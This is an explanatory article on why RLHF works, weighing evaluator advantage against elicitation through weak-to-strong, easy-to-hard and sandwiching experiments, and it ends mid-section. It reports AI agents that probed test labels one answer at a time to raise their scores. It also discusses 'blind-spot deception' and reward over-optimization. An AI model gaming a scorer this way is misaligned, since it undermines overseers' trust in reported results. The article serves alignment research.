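# Does RLHF work because evaluators out-judge the model? The evidence from weak-to-strong, easy-to-hard and sandwiching experiments

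## What does it mean that RLHF works because evaluators out-judge the model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that evaluators rate highly. The evaluators are usually people, though a second model often does some of the grading. Developers use RLHF to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and follows instructions.

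Researchers largely agree that RLHF works but disagree about why. One explanation is that human evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones more reliably than the model can, and training passes their judgement on to it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes RLHF as "very effective when human evaluators can tell if model behavior is good or bad". Another explanation is that the model had already learned a good deal about what people want from its earlier training on human text, and rough feedback was enough to bring that out. Both explanations fit the results as long as people can check the model's answers, but they predict different results once the model is better at a task than its evaluators.

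### How RLHF works

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can write fluently about almost anything, but it does not readily follow instructions, as Burns and colleagues note of the base version of GPT-4. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers before starting RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*.

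Developers first give the policy a prompt and have it respond two or more times. The responses differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends using answers from the policy itself or a closely related model. Models tend to answer differently, so a judgement about one model's answers is less reliable for another's.

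An evaluator then compares the answers and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody has written down a formula for a good answer. Some interfaces let the evaluator rate how much better the preferred answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. Because the choice is relative, as Lambert points out, both answers may be right, or both wrong, and the policy can still learn from the evaluator's preference.

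People cannot grade every answer that a policy will produce in training, so developers fit a *reward model* to the choices they have collected. This is a model that gives any answer a score. The usual recipe relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that an evaluator prefers A to B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

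P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of about 1.39 means that A has a four-in-five chance of being preferred. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over all the pairs, which makes the evaluators' choices as probable as possible under the model. This procedure doesn't check whether answers are correct, so if evaluators prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that fits their choices well will score confidence above correctness.

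The reinforcement learning step comes last. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting point. In symbols, they look for the policy π that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is the policy's answer and π₀ is the policy before this step. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the old one's, and β sets the size of the penalty for this change. Many developers then repeat the process with new comparisons. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

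Apart from the penalty term, all the information this pipeline gives the policy about good answers comes from the evaluators' choices. The reward model extends those choices to new answers, and the reinforcement learning step trains the policy on the results. Neither can independently detect an evaluator's mistakes, which is why it matters how well evaluators judge.

### Evaluator advantage and its two sources

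*Evaluator advantage* means that the evaluator ranks the policy's own answers by quality more accurately than the policy does. The restriction to the policy's own answers matters because someone who would do well in a general chemistry exam may do badly at comparing pairs of answers from a strong chemistry model, where only subtle mistakes are left.

Evaluators could out-judge the model for two reasons. They may be more capable, as when a working chemist sees a weak model's errors because she knows more chemistry. Or checking an answer may take less ability than producing one, in which case an evaluator no better than the model, or even somewhat worse, can still grade its work. The first advantage ends once models become as capable as their evaluators, but the second could last much longer, so much of the argument is about how easy checking is.

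Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation, calling this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that solutions to a large class of formal problems are quick to check but slow to find. People can also tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and compare phones they could not build. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike concludes that a human overseer who takes the evaluator's role has the easier job.

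Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet when NeurIPS tested its own process, reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees with a shared blind spot will agree about the papers they both misjudge. Leike claims only that reviews carry a meaningful signal, and he doubts that the signal tracks scientific value very well.

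He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature, for example, is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. He warns that answers constructed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest ones. He leaves open how much easier checking remains when the evaluator isn't allowed to try things out, as when she must review code without running it.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the appeal to P and NP is circular. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* he restates the conjecture that P ≠ NP as "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". He offers a counterexample from computability theory. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

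Commenters under that post answered that if you ask for a program that halts and receive one you cannot follow, you send it back. Likewise, a reader who would never have spotted a security hole in code can usually confirm it once someone else points it out. The other side replied that an adversary will look for exactly the cases that seem fine but are not, and that reviewers find their work easy only because nobody requires them to catch every problem. Sending work back is also less of an option for an RLHF evaluator than for someone who delegates a task, because the evaluator typically has to say which of two answers is better.

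More broadly, Wentworth doubts that people notice flaws in what they use. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts his outlook with that of RLHF co-inventor Paul Christiano, takes its examples from his house, including his keyboard, flip-flops and refrigerator. He argues that most such goods turn out on close study to be bad in ways that the buyer did not notice and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix what buyers cannot see. A commenter, by contrast, reports looking into popular products and finding cleverness he had missed. Neither has data, and Wentworth concedes that a proper test would be very costly.

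People who argue from the ease of checking seldom mention that the policy can check answers too, which limits the evaluator's advantage. Lambert says that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, both for humans and for AI models. If so, an evaluator exactly as capable as the policy will judge answers better than the policy writes them, but the policy should do as well as she does when asked to grade two of its own answers. To out-judge the policy as a grader too, she needs more knowledge, better tools, more time, or access to facts that the policy lacks, such as what she wanted when she asked.

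### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

Much of the debate about checking is about whether evaluators can find the flaws in a piece of work or certify that it has none. RLHF requires less of them, and a small model makes the requirement precise.

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the policy is right with probability p on each try. The policy answers twice, and an evaluator picks which answer to keep. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, she picks the right one with probability q.

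Both answers are right with probability p², and then her pick is right whatever she does. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then nothing she does can help. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). Accuracy after selection is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q. Subtracting the original accuracy p, and using p² − p = −p(1 − p), gives the change:

gain = 2p(1 − p)(q − ½)

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the share of pairs that are mixed, where the evaluator's choice affects accuracy, and (q − ½) is how much better than chance she does on them. If a policy is right 60% of the time, 48% of pairs are mixed. With q = 0.8, selection raises accuracy by 14.4 points, to 74.4%. With q = 0.45, it lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, to 57.6%.

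The formula includes neither the evaluator's own ability to answer the question nor the policy's ability to judge. Suppose the policy, shown its own mixed pairs, would pick the right answer 90% of the time. An evaluator with q = 0.8 is then a worse judge than the policy, but her feedback still adds 14.4 points. (The policy would have gained 19.2 by grading itself.) Feedback helps whenever q exceeds one half on the policy's own answers, which is a much weaker condition than out-judging the policy. An improvement under RLHF therefore shows, by itself, only that the evaluators did better than chance, not that they judged better than the policy.

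RLHF shifts the policy's probabilities rather than picking between finished answers, but evaluators must still be right more than half the time for accuracy to improve. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, evaluators who choose correctly with probability q give right answers a score lead of log(q/(1 − q)). The policy that maximizes the penalized objective then multiplies the odds of a right answer by (q/(1 − q)) raised to the power 1/β. If accuracy starts at p = 0.6 and β = 1, evaluators with q = 0.8 raise the odds from 1.5 to 6 and accuracy to about 86%, while evaluators with q = 0.45 lower accuracy to about 55%. A smaller β weakens the penalty and makes either change larger.

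A real evaluator's q varies across questions. Suppose q is 0.9 on four-fifths of the questions and 0.3 on the remaining fifth, where the policy's wrong answers look better than its right ones. The average q is 0.78, and one round of selection raises overall accuracy by 13.4 points. But on that remaining fifth, accuracy falls from 60% to 50.4%. Overall accuracy hides this drop, and further rounds against the same evaluator would deepen it. Enough rounds lead to over-optimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

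### The elicitation explanation

In the small model, feedback on one question teaches the policy nothing about the others. The *elicitation explanation* depends on feedback carrying over between questions. According to this explanation, pretraining on human writing has already taught the language model what people want and what good work looks like. It has also taught the model to imitate the many careless, rude and mistaken writers in the training text. Feedback only has to indicate which of these ways of behaving to adopt.

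Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor doesn't need to teach it that: "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows".

Early RLHF needed little feedback, which is one reason to take this seriously. Leike recalls that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 50,000 comparisons and some 300,000 training episodes, and that this raised human preference scores as much as making the model more than 100 times larger would have. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 comparisons carry at most about six kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model the details of what people value, though it could be plenty for pointing at something the model has already learned. We can't tell from this figure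 whether the pointing has to be accurate.

A variation on the small model suggests that the evaluator need not be very accurate. Suppose the pretrained policy behaves half the time like a careful writer, who is right on 90% of questions, and half the time like a careless one, who is right on 30%. Its accuracy is 60%, as before. A poor evaluator with q = 0.55 would add only 2.4 points by picking between pairs of answers. But when one answer comes from each writer, she prefers the careful writer's 53% of the time, and tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to distinguish that from chance. If training then makes the policy always behave like the careful writer, accuracy rises to 90%. It reaches 90% even on questions where she cannot tell right from wrong, or systematically gets it backwards, provided that she prefers the careful writer overall. At q = 0.45 she would prefer the careless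 writer overall, and the same process would reduce accuracy to 30%.

Several people who disagree about much else accept some form of this account. Evan Hubinger (2025) of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning are "just pulling out an existing persona in the base model", and that the field was still mostly using such amounts in November 2025. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, also holds that most of a language model's behavioral inclinations come from pretraining, and treats RLHF as "just a fine-tuning step". Leike, who defends the explanation based on easy evaluation, says that language models "come preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", including knowledge of human preferences and values. The two explanations are compatible, and he evidently believes both.

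Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope draw the most hopeful conclusion. Their essay "AI is easy to control" argues that human values cannot be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society shares them. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, quotes their claim that values "must remain simple enough to be learned by children within a few years". They argue that a model would therefore learn these values early, before it became dangerous. Pope went further in an October 2023 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. He said that alignment had probably "been basically solved" with the discovery of RLHF and of training models to imitate human demonstrations.

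Samin grants that a capable model will learn what people want, but objects that "Knowing what humans want doesn't make AI care". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a similar reply to the essay, predicts that models will care about things that match human wishes under narrow training conditions but diverge from those wishes as conditions and abilities change. Both critics are discussing far more powerful systems than those first trained with RLHF, but their objection also applies to ordinary RLHF, because a model that has read enough to know what people want has also read enough to know what people fall for. On most questions, a fallible evaluator's feedback fits two lessons equally well: "give the answer this person would want on reflection" and "give the answer this person will click on". The elicitation explanation requires training to teach the first. Burns and colleagues raise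 a related worry about future models, which will probably represent human behavior well enough to imitate the supervisor easily, mistakes included.

### What happens when models overtake their evaluators

If RLHF works because evaluators out-judge the model, it should work less well as their advantage shrinks. On the policy's own answers, q should fall towards one half, and each round of feedback should bring a smaller gain. Where wrong answers have become more convincing than right ones, training should make the model worse. The timing would depend on the source of the advantage. If evaluators judge better because they are more capable overall, the decline should begin soon after the model catches up with them. If they judge better because answers are easy to check, the decline should come later and vary by task, affecting research plans, for example, long before calculations that anyone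 can redo.

Hubinger similarly argues that supervising systems less capable than people should not be very hard, because a person can read what the model did and see whether it was bad. In November 2025 he judged that models were still "safely in the regime where we can understand what they're doing". If so, RLHF's good record up to that date is rather weak evidence about the next stage. Leike had expressed the same reservation three years earlier, comparing the situation to a game won on easy mode. Geoffrey Irving, who researches ways to supervise stronger systems, agreed when 80,000 Hours asked him whether the problem will grow because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November 2026 (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but thinks that no single current approach has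 better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

If elicitation is the main explanation, a widening gap between model and evaluator should matter much less. Feedback has to point in the right direction on average, but beyond that its quality should make only a modest difference. A more capable model has more to elicit, so the same weak supervisor should get better results from a stronger student, up to the limit of what pretraining supplied. Burns and colleagues warn that their own experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be, since their models were pretrained on vast amounts of competent human work on the same kinds of task. No comparable body of superhuman work exists, so whatever a model knows beyond the human level may be harder to elicit. Hubinger adds another limit. He expects heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world to build new,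 goal-directed behavior, and feedback would then be doing more than selecting among personas learned in pretraining.

Pope questions whether the gap will open at all. In the debate, Shapira imagined a future model that proposes a string of DNA and asks a baffled human for a thumbs up or down. Pope answered that a model's abilities stay close to its data. To become good at bioengineering, it would need data that separates good work from bad, with labels that people can at least partly interpret, and people could use the same labels for oversight. Automatic checks weaken this reply somewhat. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics in which a program pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, without human judgment. These labels are perfectly interpretable, yet a model could use them to become much better at mathematics than the people who grade its other answers. Pope's argument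 does not address whether the model would then also mislead those people on questions that no program can check.

The two explanations' predictions differ most on questions where the evaluator judges answers no better than chance. If all the benefit of RLHF comes from correct judgements of individual answers, training should leave the policy no better on those questions, or make it worse. If the feedback elicits a general way of behaving, the policy should improve on them anyway.

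### Three ways to weaken the evaluator

Researchers cannot easily observe this with people and a model that surpasses them, because somebody has to know the right answers to score the result. Three experimental designs get around this problem by deliberately handicapping the evaluator and reserving better answers or better judges for the scoring.

In a *weak-to-strong* experiment the evaluator loses accuracy throughout. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the design, train a small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. This is the weak supervisor, and its mistakes cluster on whatever a small model finds hard. They then train a much larger model, the strong student, on those flawed labels. In their experiments the student usually did better than its supervisor. For comparison they train the large model on correct labels as well, and its score is the strong ceiling.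 The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) expresses the student's result as a share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. The PGR does not reflect the size of the gap, since scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5. It also does not account for how well the student performed before training on weak labels. If the student had scored 70% from the start, the PGR would still be 0.5 even though the weak labels had not improved its score.

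In an *easy-to-hard* experiment, the evaluator can label easy cases reliably but can't label hard ones, much like a person who can grade only simple work. The student model might train on correctly answered school questions and then take a university exam. Burns and colleagues treat this setup as a close variant of the problem they study.

In a *sandwiching* experiment, the evaluators are non-experts who supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject, such as medicine. Experts who know more than the model then check how well the non-experts did. The name comes from the model's level of expertise, which is between those of the two groups. The non-experts get help, often from the model itself, and the experiment measures how much of their missing expertise the help makes up for.

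Peter Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, divide the field into two approaches. Some researchers try to "improve our evaluation ability", as sandwiching does. Others leave the evaluator unchanged and rely on the student to "just generalize correctly", which weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments test. How much we need better evaluation depends on how well students can generalize without it, and therefore on how much of RLHF's success came from elicitation.

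RLHF differs from the weak-to-strong design in a way that affects what one can infer about q. The weak supervisor labels a fixed set of examples that the student did not write. An RLHF evaluator judges answers that the policy wrote, and the policy then changes in response to her judgements, so training has already selected the next answers she sees for their appeal to her.

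## Does training still work when the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains?

Training usually still works, but how well depends on the task. In the first weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, large models trained on a small model's labels almost always became more accurate than the small model. On ordinary language tasks, they closed a good part of the gap between the small model's accuracy and what the large models achieve when trained on correct labels. They closed very little of it when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is the reward model's job in RLHF.

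### The OpenAI experiments

The models were from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and training data, but had only been pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The researchers call the small ones "GPT-2-level" and so on, after older models of similar ability.

They tested these models on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language benchmarks on ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the model reads the moves so far and predicts the best next move. The third used the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The model sees a conversation and two replies, and predicts which reply a human labeler chose.

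On the benchmarks and the ChatGPT comparisons, the small model's labels were probabilities, so the student could also learn how sure its supervisor was. In the ChatGPT data, the "correct" label is the labeler's choice, so the strong ceiling measures how well a large model can predict people's choices, which may be mistaken.

Plain training on weak labels gave its best results on the language benchmarks. The performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed above 20% even when a very weak supervisor trained a far larger student, and it often passed 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size.

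On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without puzzle training. Pretraining had already exposed these models to games between players rated 1800 or higher, and the weak labels apparently degraded some of what they had learned.

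On the ChatGPT comparisons, the PGR was about 10%. It almost never passed 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For example, if a small reward model agrees with people on 60% of comparisons and the strong ceiling is 75%, a PGR of 10% means the student reaches 61.5%.

### Three remedies

Plain training rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's mistakes along with its correct labels. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this with a *confidence loss*, which also rewards the student for trusting its own opinion:

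loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

f is the student's probability for "yes", w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty that is smallest when the prediction equals the target. Using this formula is the same as training the student towards a weighted average of w and f̂, (1 − α)w + αf̂. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, f̂ is 1. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original 0.8. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the target depends mostly on the supervisor's label at the beginning.

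With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for small students, and it hurt performance on a few datasets. The method also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", because it sets the rounding threshold to match. That makes it practical only for tasks with a few fixed categories.

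*Bootstrapping* splits a large gap between supervisor and student into several smaller ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, which does the same for the final student. On chess, training had worked well when the gap was small and badly when it was large. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept improving with student size instead of flattening out. The researchers saw only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none on the ChatGPT comparisons.

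On the ChatGPT comparisons, *generative finetuning* raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. In this method, the student practices predicting the text of all the candidate replies, good and bad, before it sees any weak labels, and it isn't told which replies people preferred. The PGR rose by this much even when the ceiling model had received the same practice. Stopping the training at the best point brought the PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point required the correct labels, so this figure estimates what a better method might achieve. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, and the student may have learned from their example.

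Wen, Qiu and colleagues got much better results on a similar task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project Anthropic published in April 2026. They had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion on public chat comparisons. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours, and their best method reached 97%.

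Several of the agents' methods use the strong model's predictions to correct the weak labels. One uses the supervisor's confidence and the untrained student's preference to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains the student on the corrected labels. It reached 78%, so a low PGR on preference data does not mean that the student lacks the knowledge.

But the agents could submit predictions without limit and have each submission scored against the correct labels, which nobody supervising a superhuman model could do. Correct labels therefore guided the search for methods, even though no student was supposed to train on them. Some agents even changed one test answer at a time to work out its label from the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked only on mathematics. When the team adapted the 78% method to Claude Sonnet 4 and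 Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

### What the results mean for the two explanations

Positive PGRs show that the student contributes something beyond its supervisor's labels, as the elicitation explanation predicts. If a student learned from each label only the answer to that question, it would at best match its weak supervisor, and the PGR would be zero. On the seven benchmarks where Burns and colleagues tried prompting, the largest models often did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as they did after full training, so they evidently had most of the ability already. The confidence loss also supports the elicitation explanation, because it works by letting the student's own predictions override its supervisor's labels.

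The supervisors did start with the advantage of having trained on correct labels for the task. An untrained student might not know what it was supposed to do, and most of the smaller models did poorly without such training. A small supervisor could therefore judge better than its student at first. But the positive results show that a student can overtake its supervisor during training, so an evaluator doesn't have to stay ahead throughout.

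The chess results fit the out-judging explanation better. The PGR fell as the gap widened, as expected if learning depends on the supervisor being ahead of the student or only slightly behind. The ChatGPT comparisons are harder to interpret, because the PGR was low at small gaps as well as large ones. Burns and colleagues list the contrast with the language benchmarks among their open questions. One possible reason is that whether a review is positive is a natural category for a model trained on millions of reviews, whereas the preferences of ChatGPT's labelers partly follow conventions that aren't stated in the pretraining text. Generative finetuning may help for that reason, since it familiarizes the student with ChatGPT-style replies.

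RLHF would still help at a PGR of 10%. If the policy in the earlier model of selection between two answers is right 60% of the time, and q is each reward model's accuracy in the example above, the student reward model, at 61.5%, would add 5.5 points to the policy's accuracy. The strong ceiling, at 75%, would add 12 points, so more than half the benefit would be lost. The researchers conclude that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work".

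### What the experiments leave out

That calculation assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the policy's answers as on the test comparisons. Burns and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train a policy against their reward models. Random errors in a reward model do little damage, but reinforcement learning can train the policy to exploit consistent ones, such as a tendency to overrate long answers. Accuracy on a test set does not distinguish the two kinds of error.

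The experiments also didn't test supervisors on the students' own answers. The supervisors labeled a fixed collection of comparisons, and the students judged replies but never wrote any. A supervisor that labels 60% of an existing collection correctly may be right less often about a strong student's own work, where the mistakes are subtler. Weak-to-strong reward models may also do worse on a different dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests them on kinds of preference that they were not trained on.

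Both omissions probably make the results overstate how well RLHF would work with a weak evaluator. But accuracy at predicting labels may be too strict a test, since the goal is for the policy to write better answers.

### Small teachers that match human labels

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, therefore looked at the answers instead. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Starting from the initial model's probabilities, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In theory, its best policy also maximizes the penalized RLHF objective, but in this experiment the student learned from a fixed collection of answer pairs.

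The teacher, OPT-125M, had 125 million parameters. It trained on half of a set of about 100,000 comparisons that crowd workers had made for Anthropic, then labeled the other half. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels, and identical students trained on the human labels for the same pairs. The small teacher's students scored slightly higher at every size, with 4.84 against 4.63 for the smallest and 6.91 against 6.69 for the largest. The same happened on a set of Reddit post summaries.

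These scores come from a "gold" reward model, a larger model that other researchers had trained on preference data. Two alternative reward models gave broadly similar results. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts and chose those from the small teacher's students about half the time. No people judged the final answers. Tao and Li repeated the comparison for the smallest student with five other random splits of the data, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with standard deviations of about 0.35. The small teacher matched the human labels, but these runs are too noisy to show that it beat them.

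This is surprising because the teacher agreed with the human labelers on only 60.6% of the pairs. To find out why its labels worked so well, Tao and Li separated the pairs where it agreed with the humans from those where it disagreed. They also reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which produces the same rate of agreement. The student scored about 2.2 before any of this training.

| Source of the labels | All pairs | Only pairs that agree with people | Only pairs that contradict people |
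|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 4.84 | 4.78 | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 3.91 | 4.57 | 1.53 |

The teacher's disagreements with people did far less harm than random ones, and most were about near-ties. Where they disagreed, the gold model scored the teacher's choice only 0.36 lower on average than the alternative, and scored it higher 44.3% of the time. In one such pair, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowd worker chose a reply that asks what the user means, while the teacher chose one that recommends kale and broccoli, which the gold model scored higher. In terms of the selection model, the teacher was more accurate on the pairs where the choice mattered more.

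Some of the improvement came from training the students to write the preferred answers before DPO, not from the comparisons. This step teaches a base model to reply like an assistant. Without it, the student trained on the teacher's labels scored 3.83 instead of 4.84. It may also explain part of the rise from 2.2 to 4.01 with labels that contradicted people's judgments.

Tao and Li also found that the size of the teacher hardly mattered, as the elicitation explanation predicts. The smallest student scored 4.84 with the 125-million-parameter teacher, 4.78 with a teacher ten times larger, and 4.91 with an eight-billion-parameter one. But all three teachers had learned from the same human comparisons, and people could still judge the answers of these fairly weak students. The small model mainly passed on human judgements, much as a reward model does in ordinary RLHF. The experiment shows that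 a small model can do this without losing much, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the people making the comparisons could no longer tell good answers from bad.

### Trusting the teacher when it is confident

If a small teacher errs mostly on close calls, it makes sense to give those less weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by

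C = 2 × (P − ½)

where P is the probability that the teacher gives to its preferred answer under the Bradley–Terry formula. A pair on which the teacher is 55% sure gets a weight of 0.1, and one on which it is 95% sure gets 0.9.

Burns and colleagues had tried something similar, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Afzali and colleagues used teachers that agreed with people on 63% to 69% of pairs, which is nearer the range where weighting by confidence should help.

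The researchers trained each teacher on 30% of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. They tested three datasets, three training objectives and two model families, with students of 13 or 14 billion parameters. A reward model compared each student's answers with those of a model trained only on the preferred answers, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Students trained on the teachers' confidence-weighted labels won 69.1% of these comparisons on average, while students trained on human labels for the same pairs won 65.8%.

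In another test, a student trained by a teacher that had seen 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, while a student trained on all of them scored 69.7%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so such a small difference is weak evidence. In a similar comparison on the same data, the student scored 69.9% when its teacher had been trained on 30% of the labels and 71.9% when it was trained on the human labels. Again, no people judged the answers.

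The method's lead over human labels mostly shrank as the students got larger. On Anthropic's comparisons, students from the Qwen family gained 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 1.8 at 14 billion. On the Reddit summaries, the lead for OPT students fell from 5.8 points to slightly below zero. The trend could reflect a shrinking evaluator advantage, since the teacher stayed the same while the students improved. But it did not hold for OPT students on Anthropic's data, and Afzali and colleagues point out that larger models start from a stronger baseline, which leaves less room to improve.

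Their most striking result for the elicitation explanation comes from Tao and Li's method, which they were trying to beat. A half-billion-parameter Qwen teacher trained this way agreed with people on just 52.6% of Anthropic's comparisons. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the teacher's unweighted labels won 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% when trained on human labels. As in the earlier example of the careful and careless writers, feedback barely better than chance may have been enough to bring out the better behavior. The teacher and the reward model used as the judge may also both favor something that the human labelers did not, perhaps longer answers. Human judges would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

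### Adding reinforcement learning and the student's own answers

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) included the missing reinforcement learning step. They fitted a reward model to a weak model's labels and trained a stronger Llama model, the student, against it. For comparison, they trained other students to imitate the answers the weak model preferred. They then looked at the students' mistakes on comparisons that people had labeled, and counted how often a student was confidently wrong about a pair the weak model had been unsure about.

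Such cases made up a larger share of the mistakes after reinforcement learning than after imitation in all four pairings of dataset and weak model. In the most extreme pairing, they made up 45.7% of the mistakes after reinforcement learning and 0.6% after imitation. The researchers call this "blind-spot deception", although nothing in the test shows an intention to deceive.

Part of the effect follows from how the measure works. In that pairing, the confidence scores of the student trained by imitation had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so they were rarely far enough from 0.5 to count as confident. After reinforcement learning, the standard deviation was about 0.30. The student's preferences had become more extreme, including the wrong ones, and the weak model could not have corrected it on these pairs. Osooli and colleagues tested only eight settings and describe the evidence as exploratory.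 They tested how the students rank existing answers, so it is unclear whether the students' own answers got better or worse.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, did train strong students on answers that the students wrote themselves. They began with a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and compared it with its own earlier version. The score of an answer y is

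Δ(y) = log π_after(y) − log π_before(y)

The student writes an answer, and the versions of the small model from before and after reinforcement learning are used to score it piece by piece. The score is positive if reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write that answer, and negative if it made it less likely. The student then shifts towards the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model.

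One student with seven billion parameters started at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, ahead of its teacher's 51.3%. Its score fell to about 50% when it trained to imitate the teacher on its own answers, but rose to 63.1% when it trained on the teacher's change instead. A student that started at 72.5%, more than 20 points above the teacher, reached 77.6%.

A weak supervisor can thus improve a stronger model, even on the stronger model's own answers, if it conveys a direction for improvement and the student does not simply copy the supervisor. But the small model had learned that direction from problems whose answers a program could check, so its feedback was based on a reliable signal. A small model trained on people's mistaken preferences would pass those on in the same way.

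## Why can a student outdo its supervisor, and when does it copy the errors instead?

Training on weak labels rewards a student for agreeing with its supervisor, mistakes included. A student that agreed perfectly would make the same mistakes, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. A student that beats its supervisor therefore falls short of its training objective, mostly by disagreeing where the supervisor is wrong. This happens when the supervisor's mistakes are harder for the student to learn than the pattern behind the correct labels.

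### Why some mistakes are hard to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a very weak supervisor as its example. The supervisor is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears in it more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled.

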